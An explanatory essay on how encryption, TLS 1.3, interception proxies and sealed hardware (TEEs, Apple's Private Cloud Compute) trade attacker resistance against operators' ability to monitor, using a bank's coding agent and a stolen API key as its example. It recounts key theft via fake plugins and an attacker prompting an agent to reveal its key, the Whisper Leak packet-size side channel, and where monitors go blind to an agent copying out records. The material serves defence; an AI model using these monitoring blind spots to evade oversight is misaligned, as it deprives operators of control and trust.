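# When security hardening against attackers reduces the operator's own ability to monitor

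## What operators need to see, and why attackers want the same view

Security hardening means changing a computer system to shrink its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to read from the system, write to it or enter it. Examples include encrypting connections, deleting files early and sealing a machine so that its own administrators cannot look inside. But the operator, who runs the system, has to know what goes on inside it, and relies on telemetry, the records a running system sends out about itself, such as logs, counters, traces and alerts. An attacker can read from the channels that carry these records, so closing a channel to keep attackers out can also cut off the operator.

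Monitorability is how reliably an operator can detect and reconstruct misuse or misbehaviour from what it can observe. Research on AI models uses a narrower definition. Guan and colleagues define it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, and they let the experimenter choose the property. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts their wording. The choice of property also matters outside the laboratory, because a system can be easy to monitor for runaway spending and nearly impossible to monitor for the theft of source code.

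Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding agent, a program that reads files, runs commands and edits code as directed by an AI model. The company that makes and serves the model is the provider, the bank that puts it to use is the deployer, and the programmers are the users. There may also be a cloud host, which rents out the machines and often resells access to the model. The provider and the bank each run part of this system, so either can be the operator. Every request from the agent carries an access key, a long secret string that the provider uses to recognise a paying customer. The attacker is a thief who gets hold of one of the bank's keys.

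Attackers have had several ways to steal keys. *JetBrains Marketplace AI Plugin Campaign 2026* (Choda, 2026) describes at least 15 fake coding assistants, installed about 70,000 times in total, that copied the keys programmers typed in. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (OECD, 2026) covers flaws, since patched, that let attackers steal keys from a widely used coding agent through a malicious code repository. A stolen key works without a password. As the identity company Okta explains, an attacker who replays one is in effect logged in without going through the login process.

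### What each party would need to notice the theft

Four kinds of record are relevant to the bank's case. An operator can use them to block a request before it does harm, detect a problem, investigate what happened, or repair the damage.

| Record | What it holds in the bank's case | Where it arises | Chief uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Prompts, the source code inside them, the model's replies | The agent's machine; the provider | Blocking harmful requests; investigating what the thief asked for |
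| Tool calls | Commands, file paths, outside services contacted | The machine that runs the agent | Blocking dangerous commands; finding which files to restore |
| Account patterns | Which key, from what address, at what hour, at what cost | The provider; the cloud host | Detecting the theft; cancelling the right key |
| Machine state | Running processes, logins, changed settings | The bank's computers; the provider's or host's servers | Investigating how the key got out; closing the hole |

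The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes through such records threat by threat. For prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model mistakes for instructions, it recommends keeping the raw prompts and the documents the model retrieved. An attack that drives up costs shows up in the number of tool calls per prompt, or in a user's bill that rises while the number of completed tasks does not. Tampering with the model's server shows up in machine state, for instance as a debugging tool attached to the running process. The paper argues that no application built on a language model can be immune to attack, so its operator should routinely prepare for incidents.

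Account patterns are sometimes the easiest way to catch someone using a stolen API key. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports on a small company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's models. Someone with its key ran up $82,314 in roughly two days, a jump that an operator could see without reading any prompts.

The same signal failed at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine when a bug switched off the login page. An attacker found the machine, prompted an agent to reveal its access key, and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff were used to enormous usage and to spurious errors about exceeding the provider's rate limits. Their dashboard did not show every user the data on rate-limited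 requests. The credits were free, so no budget ran out. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now monitors for unusual use of its keys. A large bank with thousands of agent sessions a day is probably more like METR than like the company in Mexico.

Collecting more telemetry does not always make malicious activity easier to find. *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026) grouped software packages by how much behaviour the monitoring had recorded for each, then looked for the malicious ones. In one of its two datasets, the group with the most records contained only harmless packages, whose traces were full of routine installation activity. The ranking of suspicious packages was better in the group with the fewest records than in the middle group.

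The source of the bank's records matters as much as their number. Anthropic lets customers export events from its coding agent, Claude Code, to their own collector, so the bank can see much of what its programmers' agents do. But if a thief copies the key and calls the model from another computer, the bank's collector receives nothing. Only the provider or the cloud host sees those requests, and the provider can't easily tell whether a new address belongs to a thief or a new branch office. Matching the bank's records to the provider's takes work, because in sessions that use a direct access key, Claude Code's events include an installation number and a session number but no account name, unless the bank adds one.

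### Why the attacker wants the records

Records detailed enough for an investigation tend to contain what an attacker wants to steal. A log of prompts at a bank holds source code, and probably some passwords that programmers pasted in. Anthropic's default settings reflect this risk, so exported events include the length of each prompt and reply but omit the text and the arguments of tool calls. A customer can choose to include all of these, but Anthropic advises including tool details only if the collector is approved to hold such material.

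Attackers also want to know what the operator can see. A case in PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, concerns thieves who had stolen cloud credentials. Before running any prompts, they queried the host's settings to find out whether prompt logging was on. (A thief who steals the operator's own access to the logs gets the secrets and this knowledge together.)

So customers have good reason to keep their records in-house. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders early access to AI, notes that to spot unauthorised use, a developer would need some information that defenders would find too sensitive to share. It adds that developers also have a competitive reason to monitor less, since doing so can win privacy-minded customers.

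### Two views of the same events

To model the conflict precisely, let X be the full sequence of events in the system, such as prompts, replies, commands and logins. The attacker sees some part or trace of it, A(X), and the operator sees O(X). Control theorists use the same set-up to study opacity, the property that an outside observer can never be certain a secret event took place. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) gives the intruder and the system's supervisor separate observation maps, which may differ. An observer can be sure of something only if it is true in every history that would have looked the same to that observer.

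*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example of how the same behavior can prevent diagnosis and preserve secrecy. A machine emits the signal p at every step, forever. In some runs an error occurs at one of the steps, but the machine still emits p then and afterwards. An observer who sees only the signals can therefore never discover the error. Bollig then relabels the error as a secret and changes nothing else. The machine now counts as perfectly opaque, because the observer can never tell whether the secret occurred.

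In a variant, the machine switches to a different signal, r, at some point after an error. The observer will then eventually detect the error, but there is no upper limit on how long this takes, so detection may come too late to help an operator with a thief on the account.

Suppose the attacker and operator read the same channel, and the operator has no information the attacker lacks. Then the operator's view of any history X can be computed from the attacker's, so O(X) = f(A(X)) for some function f. Let X₁ be a history in which the bank's agent edits payment software, and X₂ one in which it copies out customer records. If the bank masks its logs so that an eavesdropper cannot tell these apart, then A(X₁) = A(X₂). Then O(X₁) = f(A(X₁)) = f(A(X₂)) = O(X₂), so the bank cannot tell them apart either. *Language-based Security and Time-inserting Supervisor* (2025) uses the same relation in its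 ranking of observers, where if a stronger observer cannot distinguish two histories, a weaker one cannot either.

The way out is for the operator to have information the attacker lacks, even if it doesn't see everything the attacker sees. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) allows for incomparable views, in which each side observes events the other misses. The bank is in this position, since the thief knows what the stolen key is doing and the bank knows what its own machines are doing. Yin reports, however, that most known methods for designing a supervisor that keeps the secret assume that the two views are equal or that one includes the other. When Yin wrote, it had been an open question for nearly two decades whether any algorithm could settle the general case.

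In the model, only certainty counts, but a real bank would cancel a key on a strong suspicion. Yin also describes versions that use a probability threshold instead.

### Five differences that can separate the views

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with a secret number, the encryption key, can restore it. (The bank's access key identifies a customer and doesn't decrypt anything.) An attacker and an operator can tap the same cable, but only the operator, who has the encryption key, can read the traffic until someone steals that key.

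What an operator can see depends on where in the system the monitoring runs. Software on the programmer's laptop can record a command before the agent encrypts its traffic, at a point that an eavesdropper on the network cannot reach. The operator loses this advantage if an attacker gets onto the laptop. METR's intruder did something similar by adding their own login credential to the researcher's machine.

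Under zero data retention, the provider can check a request while processing it but keeps neither the prompt nor the response afterward, so an attacker who breaks in a week later finds nothing. The operator can't go back to those records either when it investigates a break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* puts the median time that intruders stay undetected at 14 days, up from 11, so in half of all cases the investigation starts two weeks or more after the break-in.

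An aggregate such as a daily spending total can reveal that a key has been stolen while giving away almost nothing about any one prompt. The operator and the attacker may even see the same total, because the separation depends on their wanting different information. It disappears if the operator needs to know what a particular request contained.

A program can read the prompts and pass on only a short verdict, such as that a request looks like an attempt to write malware. The customer then needs assurance that the program does nothing else with the prompts. A trusted execution environment, which is memory and processing that the machine's owner cannot read, can provide this assurance through a signed statement of which software it is running.

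In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who works on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, rejects the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into user data. Tetali argues that encryption and proven code can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The two-view model allows for that, provided the verdict is enough to answer the operator's question. But Tetali also lists incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems, and somebody may well need the original text to handle them.

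### Three ways to lose a record

When an operator "cannot see" something, there are three quite different things this might mean.

The system may never have recorded what the thief asked the model. A log is a list of entries that a program writes as it works, and if nobody has switched it on, there is nothing to recover. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log of full prompts, responses and caller identities on Amazon's cloud. This log is off by default, and even when it is on, it misses calls that go through certain other entry points. If the bank bought its model there and left the log off, it could not recover the thief's prompts. A separate service, which AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* covers, could still help the bank work out which credentials made a call.

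A record can also exist in a form the operator cannot read, such as an encrypted archive whose key has been lost. A log of hashes has a similar limit. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can practically run the calculation backwards. With a log of hashes, the bank could confirm that a file it already has is the one the agent opened, but it could not read a file it has never seen. Short texts are an exception, because an attacker can hash guesses until a fingerprint matches. For this reason, Anthropic exports the fingerprint of a customer's settings only on request.

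Finally, someone else may hold the readable record. The prompts that Claude Code exports go to the bank's collector and, through that channel, never to Anthropic. The bank can't see the provider's record of which addresses used the stolen key until the provider shares it. The bank and the provider need to agree, before the theft, on who may ask whom for what and how quickly the other has to answer, because changing the encryption won't help with this.

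## Encrypted network traffic and the loss of network inspection

A company can monitor its computers by inspecting the traffic between them. A network tap copies passing packets, and analysis software searches the copies for malware, files leaving the network, or the cause of a fault. An intruder who takes over a laptop can switch off its logging but not the tap. Most of this traffic is now encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web pages. For years companies could still read their own TLS traffic because they kept a copy of the right key. TLS 1.3, the current version, ended this practice when it came out in August 2018.

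### Reading traffic with a copy of the server's key

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which two machines agree on a secret number. From it they derive session keys, which encrypt everything that follows. Older versions often used RSA for this, a cipher with a public key that anyone can encrypt with and a private key that decrypts. Suppose one of the bank's programmers connects to a server inside the bank. Leaving out some padding, the steps are:

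1. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, the pair (N, e).
2. The programmer's machine picks a random secret s and sends c = sᵉ mod N.
3. The server uses its private key d to recover s = cᵈ mod N.
4. Both machines compute the session keys from s and two random numbers that they exchanged in the open.

The bank owns this server, so it can put a copy of d on a monitoring device. The device takes c from the tap and repeats step 3 without interfering with the connection. An eavesdropper on the same cable has c but not d. In the two-view model, the operator's view is not a function of the attacker's because the operator has d.

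A server may keep the same private key for a year or more. Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that a copy of the key can decrypt past, present and future traffic for the lifetime of the key. An investigator with a copy can therefore decrypt traffic recorded last month, but so can a thief who recorded the same traffic and steals the key today.

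TLS 1.3 replaces the RSA key exchange with Diffie–Hellman, using fresh random numbers for each exchange. A large prime p and a base g are public. The client picks a random a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the server picks a random b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises what it received to the power of its own number, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p. They then delete a and b. Most connections use an elliptic-curve version of the same steps. The server may still have an RSA key, but uses it only to sign the handshake and prove its identity. The bank's monitoring device has the RSA private key d and can see gᵃ and gᵇ, but it can't work out the shared secret from them, because nobody has a practical method for getting from gᵃ and gᵇ to gᵃᵇ on an ordinary computer.

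With forward secrecy, someone who steals a server's long-term key can't use it to decrypt recordings of earlier sessions, and neither can an investigator who holds the key. Forward secrecy was optional in TLS 1.2 and is the default in TLS 1.3.

The bank could stay on TLS 1.2, but that gets harder every year. In *TLS 1.3 & Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a set of slides from the US National Security Agency, Stanger (2026) points out that the older versions of TLS are frozen and will never get encryption that resists quantum computers. US government systems must support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030.

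### Hiding the name of the destination

TLS 1.3 also encrypts the server's certificate, which observers could read under TLS 1.2. The site's name still leaks in two places. One is the Domain Name System (DNS) lookup, in which a device asks a resolver for the site's numerical address before connecting. Devices traditionally send this request in plain text, but encrypted DNS hides it from everyone except the resolver. The bank still has a record of every lookup sent to a resolver it runs, but not of those that a program on a laptop quietly sends to an outside resolver.

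The site's name also appears in the Client Hello, the first message of the handshake, because one machine may host thousands of sites and has to pick the right certificate. Encrypted Client Hello encrypts the real name with a public key that the site publishes through DNS, and leaves only a general name for the hosting company visible. If the company serves harmless sites and a malware site from the same addresses, a filter on the network can no longer distinguish them. Encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello depend on each other, since the name would be exposed if either the lookup or the handshake were sent in plain text.

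### What operators say they lose

In the summer of 2018, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published both the TLS 1.3 standard and an account of the operators' side, *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018). The paper starts from the IETF's existing position that mass surveillance is a serious threat, but that making networks unmanageable to stop it is also unacceptable. It describes practices that encryption disrupts, including finding faults, blocking malware and spam, and detecting confidential files as they leave the network.

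Souppaya and colleagues give a longer list for companies' internal networks. Some devices log badly, or slow down so much when logging that staff switch it off. A machine between the two endpoints, such as a load balancer, may have a fault that neither endpoint can record. An intruder who controls one machine can move to the next through encrypted sessions that nobody inspects. A compromised machine may fail to log its own activity, in which case a recording of its traffic is the only independent evidence of what it did.

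Several of the draft's authors work for companies that sell traffic-inspection products, and its list reads a little like an argument for buying them. The point about compromised machines is still a good one. Logging at the endpoints, the obvious alternative to network inspection, does not weaken any connection, but it fails on a machine that an intruder controls. According to the draft, a large company would also have to collect and search terabytes of these logs.

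### Interception proxies

A proxy can make encrypted traffic readable to the bank again by splitting each connection in two. The bank installs its own certificate authority on every laptop, so the laptops accept any certificate the bank signs. When a programmer opens an outside site, the proxy creates a certificate for that site and completes the handshake in the site's place. It opens a second TLS connection to the real site and reads the data while relaying it between the two connections. The bank doesn't need the site's private key, so this works for servers it doesn't own.

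The proxy creates a new risk because one machine now handles everyone's traffic in plain text. That traffic includes the access keys that programmers send inside encrypted requests to an AI provider, so a thief who gets into the proxy can collect the keys of every programmer at the bank.

The laptop also stops checking the real site's certificate and relies on the proxy to do it. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how well proxies did this job. Each browser offers a characteristic set of options in its handshake, so if a web request names Firefox but the handshake lists options that Firefox has never supported, another program made the connection. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion handshakes from 2015 and 2016, at Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many other websites.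 They graded the connections from A, as good as a modern browser's, to F, where an active attacker could intercept and decrypt the session. Then they compared each intercepted connection with the one the browser would have made itself.

| Where the connections ended | Intercepted | Of these, less secure | Severely broken | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
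| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of less secure connections (97%, 32% and 54%), but its detailed results support the figures in the table. The Cloudflare rate is the least certain. The raw figure was 31%, which the researchers attributed to bots that misreport their browser. They filtered heavily to reach 10.9%.

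Corporate proxies did worse than interception software in general. Of the shopping-site connections that passed through one, 62.3% lost security and 58.1% were severely broken. The researchers also looked at 25 large networks with especially high interception of Firefox updates, mostly financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions. Interception made connections less secure at all but one, a bank. When the researchers tested twelve corporate proxies, eleven weakened connections at their default settings. Three didn't check certificates properly, so they could connect a user to an impostor without warning.

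These products are ten years old, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current. The twelfth proxy, from Blue Coat, copied the browser's choice of ciphers and earned an A, which suggests that careless engineering, rather than interception itself, caused much of the damage. But none of the products made the extra checks that browsers had added on top of TLS, such as consulting the browser maker's list of revoked certificates.

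### Exporting keys and reusing keys

Besides the proxy, NIST's guide describes two ways for companies to keep decrypting traffic passively under TLS 1.3. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final version in September, seven years after NIST first brought the industry together over the problem. JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank were among the collaborators. The guide covers only internal traffic to servers the company controls.

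In the first method, a small program on the server captures each session key as the server negotiates it and sends the key to a decryption device. The program labels the key with the random number that the client sent unencrypted, so that the device can match it to the right recording. This works with any version of TLS. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes the steps and warns that every connection produces another key to store, so the volume can become very large. It adds that the method preserves forward secrecy, which is true in the narrow sense that the server's long-term key cannot decrypt the recordings. However, the stored session keys can decrypt all the traffic recorded under them until they are deleted.

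The other method changes the Diffie–Hellman exchange. A central key manager picks the server's number b in advance and gives it to both the server and the decryption device. For a set period the server uses this b in every handshake, so it sends the same gᵇ each time. The device takes the client's gᵃ from the tap and computes the shared secret, (gᵃ)ᵇ. For older recordings, NIST has the analysis software send the handshake to the key manager and get back only the session keys, so the software never holds b. Once the period is over and every copy of b is gone, nobody can read that traffic.

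ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, had already standardised a version of this for company networks and data centres in *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018). It first called the protocol eTLS and later renamed it Enterprise Transport Security.

NIST tested both methods on a series of monitoring tasks. In *Scenario 3.3*, for example, a script imitated the messages an attacker uses to control malware, and an intrusion detector had to pick them out of the decrypted traffic. Such a test can show that the decryption and detection tools work together, but not how many real intrusions a bank would catch with them.

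### The dispute over reused keys

Supporters of the reused key see it as a way to get reluctant companies off TLS 1.2. NIST's *Now Available*, which announced the final guide, acknowledges that some organisations have struggled to move to TLS 1.3 because doing so would break their monitoring, and adds that moving gives them access to quantum-resistant algorithms. In the draft, Souppaya and colleagues describe the result as tunable forward secrecy with a time limit. The method requires no change to the TLS 1.3 standard and no new software on users' machines.

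Opponents object that anyone who steals a server's static private key can decrypt every session with that server from the period the key was in use. Stanger reports that the IETF's TLS working group resists concessions to company monitoring, and mentions static keys and attack surface in that context. After the 2024 draft came out, the cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson argued on the working group's mailing list that any visibility has to come from the endpoints, with authentication and as little accessible data as possible. Users at the other end of the connection also expect TLS 1.3 to behave as designed, and the draft relies on companies to inform them separately. A client could detect the static key by checking whether gᵇ repeats across sessions, but ordinary software doesn't check.

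There is disagreement over whether the reused key counts as ephemeral, meaning made for one use. NIST acknowledges that the key is ephemeral under the TLS 1.3 standard's definition but static under NIST's own rules for key exchange.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare the method with different alternatives. Changing b every day is plainly better than using TLS 1.2 with a copied RSA key, because a theft exposes a day of traffic instead of a year. But compared with ordinary TLS 1.3 and decent logging at the endpoints, the method adds a key store that is well worth stealing. How often b changes therefore matters more than what the method is called. The draft also allows a purely static key, which would leave a bank with roughly the same exposure it had under TLS 1.2.

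### What an observer can still see

Anyone on the path of an encrypted connection can still record which two addresses are in contact, when, how often, and how much data goes in each direction. The opening handshake also reveals something about the software. Durumeric and colleagues detected proxies without decrypting any connections, and they mention work at the network equipment maker Cisco that found malware offers different TLS options from browsers. A bank can look for such differences on its own network.

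The sizes and times of individual packets can reveal more than that. Two researchers at Microsoft, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used them to work out what people were asking chatbots. A chatbot usually sends its answer as it writes it, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The common ciphers preserve length, so

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

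An eavesdropper therefore gets a series of lengths and pauses that depends on the answer.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to a model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted replies of 28 models. Then they trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations, keeping back a fifth of the 100 phrasings for testing. Their score, which is 100% for a perfect classifier, combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that get flagged. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the models and above 97% on 17. Scores were lower for Amazon's and Google's models, between 71% and 84%.

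The paper also projects that if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic, the attacker could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision for 17 models. For several of these models, however, precision drops from 100% at a recall of 20% to 10.5% at a recall of 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 harmless test conversations would produce that drop. The 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on a couple of thousand harmless conversations, whereas an internet provider would be sifting through millions. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, but they also expect more training data and longer conversations to help the attacker.

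The researchers tested three defences. Adding text of random length to each message cut the score on one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but cut the score only from 98.2% to 94.8% on a second, unusually resistant model. Injecting fake packets cut the second model's score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. All these scores predate the fixes, which OpenAI and xAI deployed in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which the researchers think probably removes the practical risk from current methods. Some other providers declined to act or never answered.

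The bank's network sensor sits in the same place as this eavesdropper. If packet sizes can reveal a question about money laundering, they might also reveal that a coding agent has stopped editing code and switched to something else, and the bank could raise an alarm without decrypting anything. Padding would remove this signal too, if the bank monitors only network traffic. This loss is still hypothetical, since McDonald and Bar Or tested an attack on single chat questions, not a defence against misbehaving agents. Random padding also leaves the destination, time and rough volume visible. Sending uniform packets at a constant rate would hide the volume too, but would use much more bandwidth and add substantial delay.

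### Agents on the network

An AI agent makes far more connections than a person using a chatbot. The bank's coding agent sends a prompt and some files to the provider, receives an instruction, perhaps calls an outside tool, and sends the tool's output back to the model. It may repeat this hundreds of times in a session. TLS encrypts all of these calls, so the sensor records how many megabytes the laptop exchanged with the provider's address and with the tool's, but not what the calls contained.

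That is enough to notice a large upload to an address nobody at the bank has used before, but not to distinguish an agent that edits payment software from one that copies out customer records. Both send files to the same provider, and if the second agent passes the records to a code-hosting site that the programmers use every day, that destination looks normal too. Commands the agent runs on the laptop itself never reach the network.

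NIST's two passive methods don't work for these calls because they need access to the server, which belongs to the provider. The bank has to monitor from its own end of the connection. It can have the agent write a log, or export the session keys from the laptop, which many programs can already do for debugging. It can also send the agent's tool calls through a gateway that checks them, or put an interception proxy in front of the provider, though the proxy will then hold every prompt and access key. Even the proxy stops working if the provider adopts attested TLS, in which the client accepts only a connection that ends inside one particular sealed machine.

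## Sealed hardware that hides prompts from the provider

In confidential inference, an AI model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. This hides customers' prompts from the cloud host and can hide them from the provider too. A TEE is meant to keep the operator from seeing data, whereas encrypting network traffic does so as a side effect of keeping eavesdroppers out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) quotes an industry definition in which the aim is to limit what "the owner/operator/pwner of a platform" can access, a pwner being someone who has broken in.

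Engineers rely on hardware because large models can't practically compute on encrypted text. Homomorphic encryption would allow it in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and needed purpose-built software, but newer hardware can seal a whole virtual machine that runs ordinary programs, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta have such systems in production.

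### The path of one prompt

In an ordinary deployment, a provider that runs its own servers can read every prompt in plain text. If it rents a virtual machine instead, the host can examine that machine's memory, as *OpenPcc* (2026) points out. Suppose the bank's coding agent sends its prompt to a sealed machine instead. The details vary between products, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. As the sealed machine starts, the hardware measures its software. A common scheme hashes each component cᵢ into a running value, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any component changes the final value, m.
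2. The TEE creates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The hardware signs an attestation document containing m and the public key.
3. The agent checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares m with the value published for software that the bank trusts. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The agent encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE's private key can open it. The host's machines pass it along without being able to read it.
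5. The TEE decrypts the prompt and runs the model. The host can tell that the machine is busy but finds only scrambled data in its memory.
6. The TEE encrypts the answer with a key that the agent supplied and sends it back.

The signed attestation has to include the public key. Otherwise the host could forward a genuine attestation with its own key attached, then read whatever the agent sent. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes an outside verification service that checks that the key belongs to the machine. Google Cloud offers software that makes this check within an attested TLS session.

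This also defeats the bank's interception proxy. The proxy's key doesn't match the one in the document, so the agent refuses the connection. The bank could resume monitoring by making the proxy the client. The proxy would then check the attestation and encrypt the prompts, but it would hold them in plain text first, with all the risks of an ordinary interception proxy.

The hardware can hide the prompt from the host, but hiding it from the provider requires further safeguards, because the provider often writes the software that runs inside the TEE. The provider could write a version that sends a copy of each prompt to its own engineers, and the hardware would still sign a measurement of that version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend opening the source code to audit by everyone whose data it handles, and using a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the source gets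 exactly the same program. An auditor can then compute the measurement independently and compare it with the value in the attestation.

The model's answer needs as much protection as the prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw at Venice, which resells access to sealed models. Its customers' software sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote that field every time. An insider or intruder at Venice could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

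The provider and the host can still see some of the bank's activity. A provider that charges by use needs to know which access key came with each request and how many tokens the request used. The host can see when encrypted messages arrive and how large they are, so the packet-size attack that McDonald and Bar Or tested could still work unless the provider pads its replies. These records may be enough to detect a thief using the bank's stolen access key, but the TEE protects the thief's prompts too, so neither the provider nor the host could later look up what the thief asked.

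### The same seal around the model

A TEE can also keep the host from copying the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up most of what the provider sells. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the provider stores the weights encrypted. When a TEE starts, it sends its attestation document to a key management service. The service checks the document, then encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it back. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) also describes keeping the weights encrypted until the TEE has proved what it is running.

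A provider can seal the weights without sealing the prompts, or the prompts without the weights. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the cloud host decrypts the customer's message and passes it to the TEE in plain text. This protects the weights from the host and hides the prompt from the model's owner, but the host can still read it. A bank that buys "confidential" inference therefore needs to ask whose data is protected and from whom.

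Unlike sealing prompts, sealing weights gives the operator a useful new record, because the key service can log every release of the decryption key. A TEE needs that key when it loads the model, not for each prompt, so releases should be fairly rare, and an unplanned one is a good reason for an alarm. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs to load the weights.

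The key service is also an obvious target. If the provider uses the cloud host's key service, an attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without breaking into any TEE. RAND, a research organisation, defines five security levels for model weights, and the top two require the TEE to generate and keep the key. At those levels, a provider may seal the weights off from its own staff from the start of training.

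### What the operator can no longer see

Engineers normally have many ways to look inside a server that misbehaves. Nearly all of them could also expose a prompt.

| Tool | Ordinary use | In a strictly sealed system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory inspection from the host | Searching a running machine for malware | The host finds only encrypted memory |
| Remote shell | Logging in to a faulty server and trying commands | The designers leave it out |
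| Debugger | Pausing a program to examine its data | The TEE disables breakpoints and traces |
| Crash dump | Reading what was in memory when a program failed | It can't leave the TEE, since it may contain prompts |
| Free-form logs | Reading whatever messages programmers chose to record | Only fields approved in advance may leave |
| Performance counters | Finding slow code or unusual workloads | The hardware switches them off |

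The hardware keeps the host out of the memory, but it doesn't enforce all of these restrictions. A program inside the TEE can still log a prompt and send it out, or open a remote shell. Designers have to leave such features out of the software, and customers rely on the published measurement to confirm that they did. A monitoring agent that the cloud host installs inside its customers' virtual machines poses the same risk, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving it out to restrict the host's access.

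Performance counters tally low-level events inside a chip. Developers can use them to work out why a program is slow, but an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is computing. NVIDIA's H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with a confidential mode, disables all its performance counters when that mode is fully on, according to the company's blog post *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*.

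The H100 also restricts repairs from outside. Technicians usually reach a faulty server through a small management computer that has its own network connection and reports temperatures, inventories and counters. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip, confidential mode blocks any such path that might reach customer data and reduces the rest to an anonymous "card health" level of detail. It also disables the hardware debugging port. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) says firewalls in the chip block NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Systems. The guide also calls the standard function for timing work on the GPU inaccurate in this mode and advises against using it. Even a trusted program inside the TEE may therefore have trouble finding which step is slow.

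NVIDIA provides a developer mode, CC-DevTools, which turns the counters back on and lets the profiling tools run. NVIDIA's documents differ on how much protection remains. The white paper says that encryption stays on and only the paths the tools need are open, while the blog post says the mode runs with security protections disabled. By either description, the mode is unsuitable for a machine that holds customers' prompts.

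An engineer also can't switch a misbehaving GPU into developer mode to see what went wrong. Changing modes requires a reset, during which the GPU locks and erases its memory. The engineer has to start again in developer mode and try to reproduce the fault. The host can still shut down a suspicious machine, but doing so destroys the encryption keys, which makes it impossible to examine what was in memory.

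### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute around these restrictions instead of adding them to an existing service. Apple announced the system in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It uses Apple's own server chips and a cut-down operating system. Apple left out remote shells and interactive debuggers because a privileged administrator could use them to bypass the privacy rules during an outage. Apple calls this requirement "no privileged runtime access".

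The servers have no general-purpose logging either. Only log fields and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave the servers, so a programmer can't add a line that records a failed request, even temporarily.

Apple publishes the measurement of every production release in an append-only public log, so it cannot quietly change or remove entries. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in this log. Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can check what a given measurement stands for, and it provides a virtual research environment for running the software on a Mac.

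Suppose an unusual prompt crashes the model server. At an ordinary provider, an engineer would open the crash dump, find the prompt and run it again. Apple's engineers would have only the approved fields, which might show that crashes rose after a particular release. They could withdraw the release, or try to trigger the crash on a test machine with invented prompts. If the approved fields left out something they needed, they would have to add it in a new release, review it and publish that release's measurement too. This can work for faults that affect many users, but a crash that depends on one rare prompt could be very hard to find.

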